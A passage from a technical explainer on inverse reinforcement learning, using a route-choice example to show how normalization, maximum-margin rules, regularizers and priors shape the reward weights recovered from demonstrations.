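| Set cover | 17.16 | 0.7% | 1 second |
| Set cover, redundant inequalities kept | 66.74 | 0.6% | 12 seconds |
| Volume, 10 million sample points | 8.45 | 18.6% | 10,291 seconds |
| Random | 17.70 | 10.1% | – |

Demonstrations selected using set cover taught almost the entire policy while covering only about a fifth of the 81 states. A similar number of randomly selected demonstrations left 15 times as many errors, so the choice of states matters as well as the number.

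The volume method stopped too early. Random sample points often miss a thin cone in eight dimensions, so the method may estimate that another demonstration has no benefit. It also fails if the expert demonstrates two equally good actions in the same state. Their inequalities combine into an equation, as 3a = 2b did for routes A and B, and the set of weights that satisfy an equation has zero volume. With eight features, that set can still have seven dimensions, but the method treats zero volume as no remaining uncertainty.

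Brown and Niekum say that their greedy search approximates the smallest number of demonstrations within a factor of 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. That factor is the usual guarantee for a different problem, covering as many inequalities as possible with a fixed number of demonstrations. When a greedy search must cover all the inequalities, the usual guarantee is weaker, with a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of inequalities.

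They also claim that any weights in the full policy's cone lead to a policy as good as the expert's, unless the reward is the same in every state. This can fail on the edge of the cone. In their small grid, a weight of 0 on white and −1 on grey satisfies both inequalities, but an agent with these weights could stay on a white cell forever and never reach the goal. If the true weight on white is negative, that policy is worse than the expert's. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* avoids this by requiring a reward in the relative interior of the cone, away from its edges. There, an action ties with the expert's only if it ties under every reward in the cone. Maximum-margin methods also aim for weights away from the edges.

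The set-cover algorithm needs the expert's policy to choose demonstrations, so it helps a teacher but not an observer who can't choose which trips the driver makes. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) uses the same half-spaces with the roles reversed, choosing a robot's demonstrations so that people can predict its behaviour. It assumes that people learn by a form of IRL.

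A learner who knows that an expert chose demonstrations in order to teach can infer more than the cone alone implies. Brown and Niekum's second algorithm gives a reward a higher probability if the demonstrations are close to those a good teacher would choose for it. In a simulated task of sorting balls into four bins, tested with 50 random rewards, it learned from fewer demonstrations than ordinary Bayesian IRL. The extra inference would be unjustified for a commuter, who chooses a route to get to work rather than to teach an observer.

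## Overall scale and the randomness of the expert

A consistent cone contains every positive multiple of each of its weight vectors. Even if an optimal driver's trips narrowed the cone to a single ray, the observer would know b/a exactly but not the sizes of a and b. In the route example, the observer could determine the sizes from a soft-optimal driver's choice frequencies only because the observer already knew the temperature.

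### Two meanings of scale

"Scale" can mean the overall size of the weight vector or the unit of a single feature.

Multiplying w by a constant k above 0 multiplies the value of every policy by k. This keeps the policies in the same order, so an optimal driver behaves as before. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues call this change positive linear scaling in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). A negative constant would reverse the order, making the best route the worst.

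Changing a feature's unit changes its weight but not the reward. A weight of 1.093 per minute of gravel, for example, becomes 0.0182 per second. Unlike overall scaling, this changes the ratio b/a. The analyst chose the unit, so the driver's behaviour can't provide evidence about it.

### Only the ratio of weights to temperature affects choices

Dividing the soft-optimal expert's log-odds equation by β gives

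ln[π(a|s)/π(a'|s)] = (w/β)·[μ(s,a) − μ(s,a')] + h(s,a) − h(s,a').

The policy depends on the weights w and the temperature β only through w/β, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. For the driver who takes the three routes in 20%, 70% and 10% of trips, the weights (a, b) are (0.546, 0.506) if β is 0.5, (1.093, 1.013) if β is 1, and (2.186, 2.026) if β is 2. More trips, more routes or a longer horizon would only add equations in w/β, which cannot determine w and β separately.

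This is consistent with the theorem that a soft-optimal policy determines an unrestricted reward up to shaping, because that theorem assumes the temperature is known. Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for a Boltzmann-rational expert, who chooses actions at random but values each one as if all later choices will be optimal. Multiplying the reward by k also multiplies the differences between those values by k, so the size of the weights and the temperature are confounded here too.

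Even the signs of the weights depend on the assumption that the temperature β is positive. Replacing w with −w and β with −β leaves w/β unchanged, so the same choices also fit a driver who hates short, flat trips but tends to choose the option they like least. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a more general result by Armstrong and Mindermann. If an algorithm learns both a reward and a model of the expert's behaviour from the same data, and favours explanations that are simple overall, some degenerate explanations always remain.

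Fitting a soft-optimal model to an optimal driver also gives misleading weight sizes. Suppose the driver takes B on every trip and the observer assumes β = 1. Weights of (1, 1) give B a probability of 67%, (5, 5) give it 99.3%, and (10, 10) give it 99.995%. Scaling the weights up always improves the fit, so no finite weights fit best. If the fitting algorithm stops at (10, 10), its stopping rule determined that size.

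### Choosing a unit for reward

For a single driver, the undetermined scale is more a choice of unit than a fact about the driver. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, write the utility of an option with features x as α·x + ε/σ, where ε is a random shock and a larger σ means less randomness. Because "utility has no units", they can multiply the whole expression by σ to get (σα)·x + ε without changing the choices. Similarly, (w, β) and (2w, 2β) describe the same driver in different units of reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls this kind of ambiguity superficial in some ways.

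Once the analyst chooses a unit, the temperature can be estimated. Suppose the toll on route D, which had a weight of about 3.316 at β = 1, is £1. Dividing the weights and the temperature by 3.316 expresses them in pounds. The driver would then pay 33p to avoid a minute of gravel and 31p to avoid a hill. The temperature is 30p, so a route worth 30p more than another is chosen about 2.7 times as often. EPFL's *Moneymetric and heteroscedastic specification*, a worked example for choice-modelling software, similarly fixes the coefficient on cost at −1, which expresses the other coefficients as willingness to pay in Swiss francs, and estimates the scale of the randomness.

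The size of the weights matters when someone combines the learned reward with a term of fixed size. Suppose an engineer rescales the driver's weights to length one, which gives (0.733, 0.680), and builds a robot that always takes the route with the highest reward. The robot takes B, as it would with the original weights. The engineer then subtracts 1 from B's reward because B passes a school. The robot switches to A, although it would still take B with the original weights.

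The same problem arises if the engineer simulates the driver with the rescaled weights but leaves the temperature at 1. The simulated driver takes the routes in 25%, 59% and 16% of trips. Reproducing the real frequencies requires a temperature of 0.671. Only one number is undetermined, so once the engineer has fixed the length of the weight vector, also fixing the temperature at 1 imposes a false constraint.

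### How the usual normalizations compare

The table shows the weights (a, b) of the same driver under five conventions, first with gravel in minutes and then in seconds.

| Convention | Gravel in minutes | Gravel in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature is 1 | (1.093, 1.013) | (0.0182, 1.013) |
| Weight on hills is 1 | (1.079, 1) | (0.0180, 1) |
| Largest weight is 1 | (1, 0.927) | (0.0180, 1) |
| Length is 1 | (0.733, 0.680) | (0.0180, 0.9998) |
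| Absolute values sum to 1 | (0.519, 0.481) | (0.0177, 0.982) |

In the top two rows, switching to seconds divides the weight on gravel by 60 and doesn't change the weight on hills. In the other rows, the weight on hills changes too, even though the hills and their unit stay the same.

**Fixing the temperature** is the usual convention in maximum-entropy IRL and in discrete-choice models. Kang sets the entropy weight to 1 to match random shocks of unit scale. This convention doesn't require knowing the sign of any weight, and it allows for a driver who is indifferent between all routes and has weights of zero. None of the other conventions in the table can represent that driver at any finite temperature. But fixing the temperature gives no answer for an optimal expert, because the best-fitting weights are infinite.

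Different models also fix the randomness at different levels. In the standard logit model, the shocks have a variance of π²/6, or about 1.6, according to *The BCHOICE Procedure*, a SAS software manual. Setting the variance to 1 instead would change this driver's weights to (0.852, 0.790). The manual, citing Train's 2009 textbook on discrete choice, describes the coefficients as effects relative to the standard deviation of the unobserved factors.

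We can fix the overall scale by rescaling any non-zero weight vector, whatever its signs, to have length one or absolute values that sum to one. However, one weight is in reward per minute and another in reward per hill, so their sum has no meaning until someone chooses the units.

When one weight is much larger than the rest, errors in the smaller weights can also be hard to detect. Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, test their method on a sailing problem with true weights of −1, −2, −3, −4, −100,000 and −3, where the −100,000 is the penalty for sailing into the wind. When the weight vector is rescaled to length one, the other weights lie between −0.00001 and −0.00004. A learned vector that set them all to zero would differ from the true one by only 0.004 degrees, although it would treat every other direction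 of sailing as equally good.

Unidentified directions cause a similar problem. If a fitting algorithm happens to give the unavoidable fee a weight of −10, rescaling the weight vector to length one shrinks *a* from 0.733 to 0.108. The analyst should therefore remove unidentified directions before normalizing.

Qu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization*, require the weights to be non-negative and to sum to one. This rules out the zero solution and keeps the reward bounded, as their error guarantee requires. But it assumes that the analyst knows the sign of every weight. The route driver's weights on gravel and hills are −a and −b, so the constraint excludes them unless the analyst first reverses the sign of both features.

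Bounding every weight, as Huang and colleagues do with limits of −1 and 1, doesn't determine the overall scale. If a weight vector satisfies the limits, so does half of it, and so does zero. The limits fix the scale only when the fitting objective favors scaling the weights up until one reaches its limit, as in the third row of the table.

If the temperature is fixed at 1, a bound on the weights is an assumption about how strongly the driver responds to each feature, and how restrictive it is depends on the units. With gravel measured in hours, the driver's weight on it would be 65.6. A limit of 1 per hour would force the observer to conclude that the driver barely minds gravel, while the same limit per minute would have little effect.

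Fixing one weight gives the most readable results when the chosen feature is money, but that weight must clearly not be zero and its sign must be known. Suppose the driver's employer pays most of the tolls, and the data are consistent with any toll weight from −0.05 to 0.15. At 0.15, a minute of gravel is as bad for the driver as paying £7.29 in tolls. At 0.01 the equivalent toll is £109, and below zero it is negative.

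An optimal driver's trips may not reveal that the assumed sign is wrong. A driver who always takes A may dislike both gravel and hills, or may enjoy both. Setting a = 1 excludes the driver who enjoys both before the analyst looks at the data. The trips then imply that b is at least 1.5, so the analyst concludes that the driver dislikes hills more than gravel.

### What the size of a weight can mean

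The weights don't measure importance, because their relative sizes depend on the units of the features. When the weights are scaled so that their absolute values sum to one, gravel appears to account for 52% of the driver's concerns if it is measured in minutes and less than 2% if it is measured in seconds. Fixing the temperature doesn't remove this dependence.

The ratio of two weights, stated with its units, stays the same under both kinds of rescaling. Every entry in the table implies that a hill is as bad as about 56 seconds of gravel, if the data identify both weights. When the observer also recorded dust, the data determined only a + 2c, so the ratio of b to a was unknown as well.

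Multiplying each weight by the difference in its feature between two routes also removes the feature's unit. Compared with B, route A has three more minutes of gravel, which lowers its reward by 3.28 units, and two fewer hills, which raises it by 2.03. Gravel matters more in this comparison, but hills matter more between B and C, so which feature matters more depends on the routes as well as on the driver.

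Multiplying the reward by a positive constant doesn't change how policies rank by expected reward. It changes the differences between their values, which shaping leaves unchanged, but it preserves the ratios of those differences. In every row of the table, for example, B's lead over C is 1.55 times its lead over A.

In transport research, the best-known ratio is the value of time, which is the weight on travel time divided by the weight on cost. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, add the condition that time and cost must be exogenous, meaning unrelated to whatever the analyst left out. Suppose the toll road is also smoother, which is worth one unit of reward to the driver at β = 1. The true weight on the toll is then 4.316 instead of 3.316, and the driver would pay 25p instead of 33p to avoid a minute of gravel. No normalization can correct this error, because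 it comes from a missing feature.

### Comparing drivers whose randomness differs

Suppose a second driver takes A, B and C in 28%, 52% and 20% of trips. At β = 1, this driver's weights are (0.546, 0.506), half those of the first driver. The trips fit equally well whether the second driver cares half as much about gravel and hills, or cares just as much but chooses at twice the temperature.

If the observer assumes that the two drivers share the same weights, the second driver's temperature must be twice the first's. Different ratios b/a would have ruled out this assumption, but equal ratios don't prove that the weights are equal.

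Different ratios show that tastes differ, but not which taste differs. If one driver has weights of (1, 1) on gravel and hills and another has (2, 1), the second may dislike gravel more or hills less. Prices have the same limitation. If one driver would pay 60p to avoid a minute of gravel and another would pay only 30p, the first may simply care less about money.

Hess and Train show how this affects models that let the weights vary across a population. People whose choices depend more on factors outside the model have smaller coefficients on everything in it, so all the coefficients tend to be large together or small together. Tastes can also make coefficients correlated. Buyers of household appliances who respond strongly to rebates may also respond strongly to cheap financing, while people who dislike borrowing may want rebates but not loans. If the two coefficients have a correlation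 of 0.3, the analyst can't tell how much of it comes from each of these tastes and how much from differences in randomness.

The generalized multinomial logit, a popular model, includes a parameter that researchers often interpret as the variation in randomness. In the model's usual form, this parameter alone must account for every correlation between the coefficients. A model with 22 features, like the one for Pittsburgh's taxis, could have 231 correlations. Hess and Train conclude that the parameter captures any correlations that exist, and that published claims to have separated randomness from taste are wrong.

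The weights estimated for a single driver can also change when the driver's tastes do not. Tran and colleagues note that the entropy term may represent unobserved influences or limited precision, and that the two interpretations lead to different predictions about what would happen if circumstances changed. If the driver sometimes misjudges the routes, a clearer navigation display might lower the temperature. An observer who keeps β at 1 would then see every estimated weight grow by the same factor, and might conclude that the driver now dislikes gravel and hills more.

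## Choosing weights by maximum margin

An observer who sees the driver take route B every day can conclude only that b/a lies between 1/3 and 3/2. To predict trips on another map or to program a robot, the observer must choose one weight vector from this cone. The maximum-margin rule chooses the weights that give the expert's behaviour the largest reward advantage over the alternatives.

The gaps grow with the weights, so the rule needs a limit on the size of the weights. Suppose the weight vector must have length one. B then beats A by 3a − 2b and C by 3b − a, and the observer wants the smaller of these gaps to be as large as possible. Equal weights on gravel and hills give gaps of 0.71 and 1.41. Moving some weight from hills to gravel raises the smaller gap and lowers the larger one until they meet:

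3a − 2b = 3b − a, so 4a = 5b.

The solution has (a, b) proportional to (5, 4), which is (0.781, 0.625) at length one. Both gaps are then 7/√41 ≈ 1.09. Zero weights also belong to the cone, but their margin is zero, so they are never the solution when a positive margin is possible.

### Ng and Russell's linear program

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* introduced the preference for large gaps as a "natural heuristic" for choosing among the many rewards that fit. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, restate the program for a reward R(s) that depends only on the state. Let G(s,a') be the expected value of the next state after the expert's action in s, minus its expected value after an alternative action a'. Both values assume that the agent follows the expert's policy afterwards. The program is

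maximize Σ_s min_{a'} G(s,a') − λ Σ_s |R(s)|

subject to G(s,a') ≥ 0 for every s and a', and |R(s)| ≤ R_max.

The minimum selects the best alternative in each state, and the constraints keep the reward among those that make the expert optimal. The limit R_max stops the gaps from growing without bound. The penalty λ favours rewards that are zero in most states, but if λ is too large, the program returns a reward of zero everywhere. G is linear in the reward, so substituting R = Φw makes G linear in the weights.

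With infinitely many states, it is impossible to write down every constraint. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), Ng and Russell handled this case by sampling the constraints, assuming a linear reward, bounding the weights and penalizing violations instead of enforcing the constraints strictly. The penalty is necessary because there may be no linear combination of the features that makes the expert optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that if the observer has nothing but recorded trajectories, the algorithm compares the expert with a growing list of policies, each optimal for an earlier guess at the weights.

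The main program adds up the gaps over all states, so its solution can have a tie in one state if that allows a larger gap in another. Zhu and colleagues tested it on a 16-by-16 grid, where it took 1.65 seconds. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, and its optimal policy matched the expert's action in 94% of states. The constraints make the expert's action optimal everywhere, so the other 6% are presumably ties or gaps too small for the solver to distinguish from ties.

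### Abbeel and Ng's iteration

Abbeel and Ng instead maximize the smallest gap, and they compare whole policies by their feature expectations. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w and the largest margin t such that w·μ_E ≥ w·μ(π) + t for every policy π found so far, with the length of w at most one. Here μ_E is the expert's feature expectations.
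3. Stop if t is below a chosen tolerance.
4. Otherwise, compute an optimal policy for w, add it to the list and return to step 2.

The limit on length makes step 2 a quadratic program instead of a linear one. A support vector machine solves the same problem when it separates two groups of points with the widest possible gap. Here one group is the expert's point, and the other is the points for the policies found so far.

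In the route example, suppose the algorithm starts with A. Comparing B with A alone gives (a, b) proportional to (3, −2), which describes a driver who dislikes gravel and enjoys hills. Such a driver would take C, so C joins the list. Comparing B with both A and C gives (5, 4), and B is the best route under these weights. B then joins the list, so the margin in the next round is zero and the algorithm stops.

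The weights from that final round are useless, because every weight vector of length at most one in the cone gives a margin of zero. An analyst who wants an estimate would have to use the weights from the previous round. Abbeel and Ng designed the algorithm to match the expert's performance, and it returns a list of policies.

On a plot of gravel against hills, the margin is the distance from B to the straight line between A and C, and the weights are perpendicular to that line. Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler projection method, which keeps a single reference point that starts at the first policy's feature expectations. Each round, the method draws a line through the reference point and the newest policy's feature expectations, then moves the reference point to the place on that line closest to the expert's feature expectations. The new weights point from there towards the expert's feature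 expectations. This method needs no quadratic-program solver, and on 128-by-128 grids it converged slightly faster than the max-margin version.

### Margins that grow with the difference

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, wanted a robot to learn from example paths on several maps. They require the demonstrated path to beat very different paths by more than it beats similar ones. For n examples, where example i has feature totals f_i, they

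minimize ½‖w‖² + (K/n) Σ_i β_i ζ_i^q

subject to w·f_i + ζ_i ≥ w·f(y) + L_i(y) for every possible path y on map i.

The loss L_i(y) measures how much path y differs from the demonstration, and it is zero for the demonstration itself. The slack ζ_i is the amount by which example i misses its required margin, and K sets how heavily slack is penalized. β_i can correct for examples of different lengths, and q is 1 or 2. This version fixes the required margins and minimizes the length of the weights, instead of fixing the length and maximizing the margin. If A and C both have a loss of 1 and K is large, the weights are (5/7, 4/7), which point in the same direction as before.

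However, the weights depend on the loss. Ratliff and colleagues suggest using the number of states on a path that the teacher did not visit, and they got somewhat better results by treating nearby paths more leniently. Suppose C leaves the demonstrated route for twice as many road segments as A does, so that its loss is 2. The required gaps become 3a − 2b = 1 and 3b − a = 2, which give weights of (1, 1). If A has the loss of 2 instead, the weights are (8/7, 5/7). The same driver behaviour therefore gives an estimated b/a of 0.8, 1 or 0.625, depending on how the analyst measures the difference between roads.

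Scaling the margin does solve one problem with a fixed positive margin, which cannot hold against every mixture of A and B. A policy that takes A on one trip in a hundred and otherwise takes B falls short of B by only a hundredth as much as A does. Under Ratliff and colleagues' rule, the mixture's loss is also a hundredth of A's, so the mixture's constraint holds whenever A's does.

A map can have too many paths to list, so at each step of fitting, Ratliff and colleagues run a fast planner to find the path with the highest reward plus loss. They then move the weights towards the demonstration's features and away from that path's features, while shrinking the weights slightly. In one experiment, they trained the planner on a single path drawn over a satellite image. When the path followed the road, the planner kept to roads in a different part of the image, and when the path went through the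 trees, the planner stayed among trees.

### When the units decide the answer

Without route C, the driver's only alternative to B is A. The observer learns that 3a ≥ 2b, which half of all directions satisfy. The maximum-margin weights are (3, −2), as in the first round of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. These weights describe a driver who likes hills, but the observed choice is just as consistent with a driver who dislikes them, such as one with a = b = 1. The rule gives hills a favourable weight only because B has more of them than A.

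The answer also depends on how the observer measures hills. In units ten times smaller, B has 20 units of climbing and the gap is 3a − 20b, where b is now the weight per small unit. The solution is (3, −20), which is (3, −200) per minute and per hill. Using smaller units makes the driver's apparent enjoyment of hills a hundred times stronger relative to their dislike of gravel. One factor of ten comes from the larger coefficient on b, and the other from converting b back to a weight per hill.

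Other limits on the weights give still other answers. The table shows the direction of (a, b) in the original units.

| Limit on the weights | A, B and C open | Only A and B open | Only A and B open, hills measured in small units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length at most 1 | (5, 4) | (3, −2) | (3, −200) |
| Each between −1 and 1 | (5, 4) | (1, −1) | (1, −10) |
| Absolute values sum to at most 1 | (5, 4) | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |

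In the bottom row, switching units turns a driver who cares only about gravel into one who cares only about hills.

With a limit on length, the solution is always a combination, with non-negative coefficients, of the comparisons that bind, which are those with the smallest gap. When all three routes are open, both comparisons bind, and

19 × (3, −2) + 22 × (−1, 3) = 7 × (5, 4).

With d features, d independent binding comparisons give d − 1 equations between gaps, which determine the direction of the weights. The gap between two routes is an amount of reward, so it doesn't depend on the units of the features. This is why (5, 4) is still chosen after the change of units, although the margin rises from 1.09 to 1.40. If fewer comparisons bind, the limit on the weights determines what the equations leave undetermined, and that limit does depend on the units.

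More routes don't guarantee more binding comparisons. If the driver always takes A, only the comparison with B binds, even though C is open. The estimated weights are (−3, 2), which describe a driver who enjoys gravel, and they become (−3, 200) if hills are measured in the smaller units. A feature that is equal on every route, like the fixed fee, differs by zero in every comparison, so its weight is zero when the length of the weight vector is limited.

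Changing the units can also change which comparisons bind. Suppose a new route has 2 minutes of gravel and 2.1 hills, which is worse than B in both respects. Every driver in the cone would reject it, so its inequality is redundant. But its small gap, a + 0.1b, changes the maximum-margin answer. The estimated b/a falls from 0.8 to 0.69 with the original units and rises to 0.95 with the smaller ones. A different pair of comparisons binds in each case. The maximum-margin weights therefore depend on more than the cone, and an observer can change the estimate by adding an alternative that provides no information.

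Ratliff and colleagues mention that some planners need every step to have a positive cost, and that an analyst can enforce this by setting weights with the wrong sign to zero. With only A and B open, hills would get a weight of zero in any units. But this assumes the analyst already knows that the driver doesn't enjoy hills, and the analyst still doesn't learn how much the driver dislikes them.

### Near-ties

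*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* proposed large gaps as a heuristic for choosing weights, but some later descriptions treat them as a fact about the expert. For example, *Learning from Failures* (2025) describes the intuition behind maximum-margin IRL as the idea that the expert's policy outperforms all alternatives by a defined margin under the true reward.

An optimal driver's chosen route need not beat the alternatives by a wide margin. A driver with weights of (1, 0.35) also takes B every day, although B beats C by only 0.05. The size of the gap depends on the road layout as well as the driver's preferences. The maximum-margin rule would still estimate b/a as 0.8 for this driver, more than twice its true value.

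An estimate can still be accurate when the margin is small. The two routes very close to B, which earlier narrowed b/a to between 0.45 and 0.55, reduce the largest possible margin from 1.09 to 0.009. The estimate of b/a is then 0.495, which is off by at most about 0.055 if the driver is optimal.

On an open grid, going right and then up can give exactly the same feature totals as going up and then right. The gap between the two paths is then zero under every weight vector, so maximizing the smallest gap no longer favours any weights in the cone over the others. Ng and Russell's sum is less sensitive to ties, because a tied state adds zero to the total and the program can still increase the gaps in other states.

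In maximum margin planning, an exact tie can make a demonstration uninformative. Suppose that a separate road T has the same gravel and hills as B, and that A, C and T each have a loss of 1. No weights can give B a higher reward than T, so the slack must be at least 1. With a slack of 1, zero weights also satisfy the constraints for A and C, so the method returns zero weights even if the driver takes B on every trip. If T instead shares most of its length with B and has a loss of only 0.2, the method recovers the direction (5, 4). A tie is therefore harmful when the two roads are far apart on the map but equally attractive to the driver.

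Maximum margin planning has a similar problem when a driver varies their route. Suppose an analyst treats each trip as a separate example, gives every different route a loss of 1 and penalizes the length of the weight vector only lightly. If the driver takes A, B and C in 20%, 70% and 10% of trips, maximum margin planning estimates b/a as 0.8, and the estimate is the same if the frequencies of A and C are swapped. The soft-optimal equations give 0.93 for the original frequencies and 0.68 for the swapped ones. If the frequencies are 30%, 45% and 25%, no route has a majority and maximum margin planning returns zero weights, whereas the soft-optimal equations give (0.34, 0.31).

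Ziebart and colleagues made this criticism when they proposed maximum-entropy IRL, arguing that margin planning has significant drawbacks when no policy is much better than the others, which noise can often cause. The results of Barnes and colleagues on Google Maps are consistent with this. With a plain linear reward, margin-based methods reproduced 42.4% of driving trips exactly, compared with 45.2% for maximum-entropy IRL and 42.7% for a hand-designed rule based on travel time and penalties. For two-wheelers, the figures were 46.9% for margin-based methods, 49.1% for maximum-entropy IRL and 44.8% for the hand-designed rule. Barnes and colleagues attribute the weakness of margin planning to real-world noise, but their comparison doesn't separate near-ties from other kinds of noise.

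### What a margin protects against

Ratliff and colleagues defend the margin as a source of robustness. They don't assume that the true reward has a margin, or even that the expert has an underlying reward function.

If the weights have length one, an error of size δ in the expert's feature totals changes each gap by at most δ. With weights in the direction (5, 4), B therefore remains the best route as long as the error is below 1.09. With equal weights on gravel and hills, B might no longer be the best route if the error exceeds 0.71. This difference matters when the observer estimates feature expectations from a few trips.

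However, the size of an error that combines minutes and hills depends on the units too. An analyst who wants this protection could measure each feature in multiples of its own standard error, which would make errors in different features comparable. This gives a reason for choosing particular units, but it doesn't make the weights describe the driver more accurately. Suppose only A and B are open, and the observer counts hills almost exactly but measures gravel roughly. Rescaling then makes the units for hills very small, and the estimated weights approach those of a driver who loves hills and hardly cares about gravel. Those weights are the safest way to make B beat A, because they rely on the feature the observer measured best.

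A perfect record can be evidence of a wide margin if the driver is soft-optimal. At temperature 1, a driver whose weights have length 5 and direction (5, 4) would take B on 100 trips in a row with probability 0.43. With equal weights of the same length, the probability is 0.05, because A's reward is closer to B's. But longer weights would also make a perfect record more likely, because they widen the reward gaps relative to the temperature. To treat the record as evidence for the ratio (5, 4), the observer has to limit the length of the weights, so the choice of units matters here as well.

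### Other central weights

The maximum-margin rule gives more influence to routes with small feature differences from B, because their gaps tend to be small. An analyst can remove this effect by dividing each comparison by its length, as Brown and Niekum did before searching for redundant inequalities. In the route example, the solution then bisects the cone's angle, with b/a = 0.76.

The analytic centre depends on all the inequalities instead of just the tightest ones. It is the set of weights that maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the amounts by which the weights satisfy each inequality. The logarithm falls without limit as an amount approaches zero, which keeps the centre away from every edge. Multiplying an inequality by a positive constant doesn't move the centre, because that only adds a constant to the sum. The cone is unbounded, so the analyst also needs limits on the weights,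 which add more logarithms to the sum.

| Rule | b/a, original units | b/a, hills measured in small units |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Maximum margin, comparisons scaled to length one | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Analytic centre, weights between −1 and 1 | 0.78 | 0.92 |

In this example, only the original rule gives the same answer in both units. The analytic centre would too if the analyst fixed the scale by holding the sum of the two gaps constant instead of limiting the weights. The sum of the gaps' logarithms is then largest when the gaps are equal, which gives (5, 4) again.

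Redundant inequalities can move the analytic centre even if they are far from binding. The inequality from the earlier route E, with five minutes of gravel and five hills, is redundant and has no effect on the maximum-margin weights, but adding it moves the analytic centre's b/a from 0.78 to 0.80 in the original units. An analyst who uses this centre should therefore remove redundant inequalities first.

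Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, use the analytic centre of the remaining region of weights to choose each question. They show a person two hypothetical trajectories, and the answer rules out the weights on one side of a plane. Because the plane is placed using the centre, either answer removes a substantial part of the region. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of features times the logarithm of the required precision. When answers are hard to obtain, Shi and Knox recommend the volumetric centre, which removes more of the region per question but is more complicated to calculate.

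They start from a box in which every weight is between 0 and 1, which assumes that the signs of the weights are known. If the signs are unknown, they suggest a box from −1 to 1. Both boxes depend on the units of the features. A poorly placed centre matters less in their method than in IRL, because the person's later answers can narrow down the weights. In IRL, an observer who has only the driver's trips must use the centre as the estimate.

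## Regularizers, priors and the choice of feature basis

Maximum-margin weights can depend on the units of the features because the rule limits the length of the weight vector. The same problem affects any method that adds a regularizer (a penalty on the size of the weights) to its fitting objective, and Bayesian methods, which start from a prior probability for each weight vector. Penalties and priors help with noise in small samples. But where the demonstrations leave a direction undetermined, the penalty or prior alone determines the weights along it, and the result depends on how the analyst expressed the features.

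### One set of rewards, two descriptions

Suppose the analyst replaces hills with a discomfort score, equal to minutes on gravel plus hills. The routes become

A = (4, 4), B = (1, 3), C = (0, 5).

Subtracting gravel from the score gives back the hills, so the two pairs of features have the same reward span. Call the new weights −a' on gravel and −b' on the score. The reward is

−a'·gravel − b'·score = −(a' + b')·gravel − b'·hills,

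so a' = a − b and b' = b. A penalty on the squared length of the new weights is therefore

a'² + b'² = (a − b)² + b²,

while the penalty on the old weights was a² + b². The two penalties can rank the same rewards differently. The weights (a, b) = (1, 1) have a penalty of 2 in the old features and 1 in the new ones. The weights (0.8, 1.1) have penalties of 1.85 and 1.30. The old features favour (0.8, 1.1) and the new ones favour (1, 1), although route B is best under both.

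In general, let the new features be Tφ, where T is an invertible matrix. A weight vector w' on the new features gives the reward w'·Tφ = (Tᵀw')·φ, so the same reward has the weights w = Tᵀw' on the old features. Solving for w' and taking its squared length gives

‖w'‖² = wᵀ(TᵀT)⁻¹w.

This is a different quadratic penalty on the original weights unless T is a rotation or a reflection. Changing a feature's unit is the special case where T is diagonal.

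The difference can reverse a conclusion about the driver. Suppose only A and B are open, and the soft-optimal driver takes A twice for every seven trips on B. At temperature 1, these trips give a single equation, 3a − 2b = ln 3.5 ≈ 1.253. The shortest weight vector on gravel and hills that satisfies it is (a, b) = (0.289, −0.193), which describes a driver who enjoys hills. The shortest vector on gravel and the discomfort score also reproduces the trips exactly, but it corresponds to (a, b) = (0.501, 0.125), which describes a driver who dislikes hills.

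If C is open too, exact frequencies determine both weights, and a very small penalty has almost no effect in either basis.

### How penalties divide a weight between duplicates

The observer who also recorded dust, at two units for every minute on gravel, could learn only that a + 2c ≈ 1.093. Ridge, which penalizes squared length, and lasso, which penalizes the sum of absolute values, each select one pair (a, c) from the line defined by this equation.

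Under ridge, the best pair is the point on the line closest to zero, which lies in the direction (1, 2):

(a, c) = 1.093 × (1, 2)/5 = (0.219, 0.437).

One unit of weight on dust contributes twice as much to a + 2c as one unit on gravel, so the lasso penalty is smallest when all the weight is on dust, which gives (0, 0.546). An analyst who reads the weights literally would conclude from ridge that the driver dislikes both gravel and dust, and from lasso that gravel doesn't matter. The data don't favor either conclusion, because the two pairs of weights give the same reward on every route.

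If the observer measures dust in units four times larger, each minute on gravel raises only half a unit. Lasso now gives (1.093, 0), so the driver appears to care only about gravel. Ridge gives (0.874, 0.437), which attributes 20% of the combined effect to dust instead of 80%. If the two columns are identical, ridge divides the weight equally, while the lasso penalty is the same for every division into non-negative parts, so the answer depends on how the solver searches.

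Duplicate features can also change how a penalty affects the estimates for other features. Ridge can produce a combined weight of A = a + 2c with a squared length of only A²/5, compared with A² when gravel is the only column. Recording dust therefore makes the penalty on the combined weight one-fifth as large. With only A and B open, the estimate for hills changes from −0.193 to −0.051, although dust added no information about the driver. The estimated reward itself changes in that case, as well as how the weights describe it.

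### Priors over weights and directions

Ridge and lasso each find weights with the highest posterior probability under a particular prior. For ridge, the prior is a Gaussian centred on zero with equal variance for each weight. For lasso, the prior falls off exponentially with each weight's absolute value.

A Bayesian observer can report the whole posterior distribution instead of a single point, and so show the remaining uncertainty. But the shape of that uncertainty still comes from the prior. Let v be an unidentified direction and write the weights as w₀ + tv, where w₀ holds the part that behaviour can determine. Every t gives the demonstrations the same probability, so Bayes' rule gives

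p(t | w₀, data) ∝ p(data | w₀) · p(t | w₀) ∝ p(t | w₀).

For a fixed w₀, the posterior along v is the prior.

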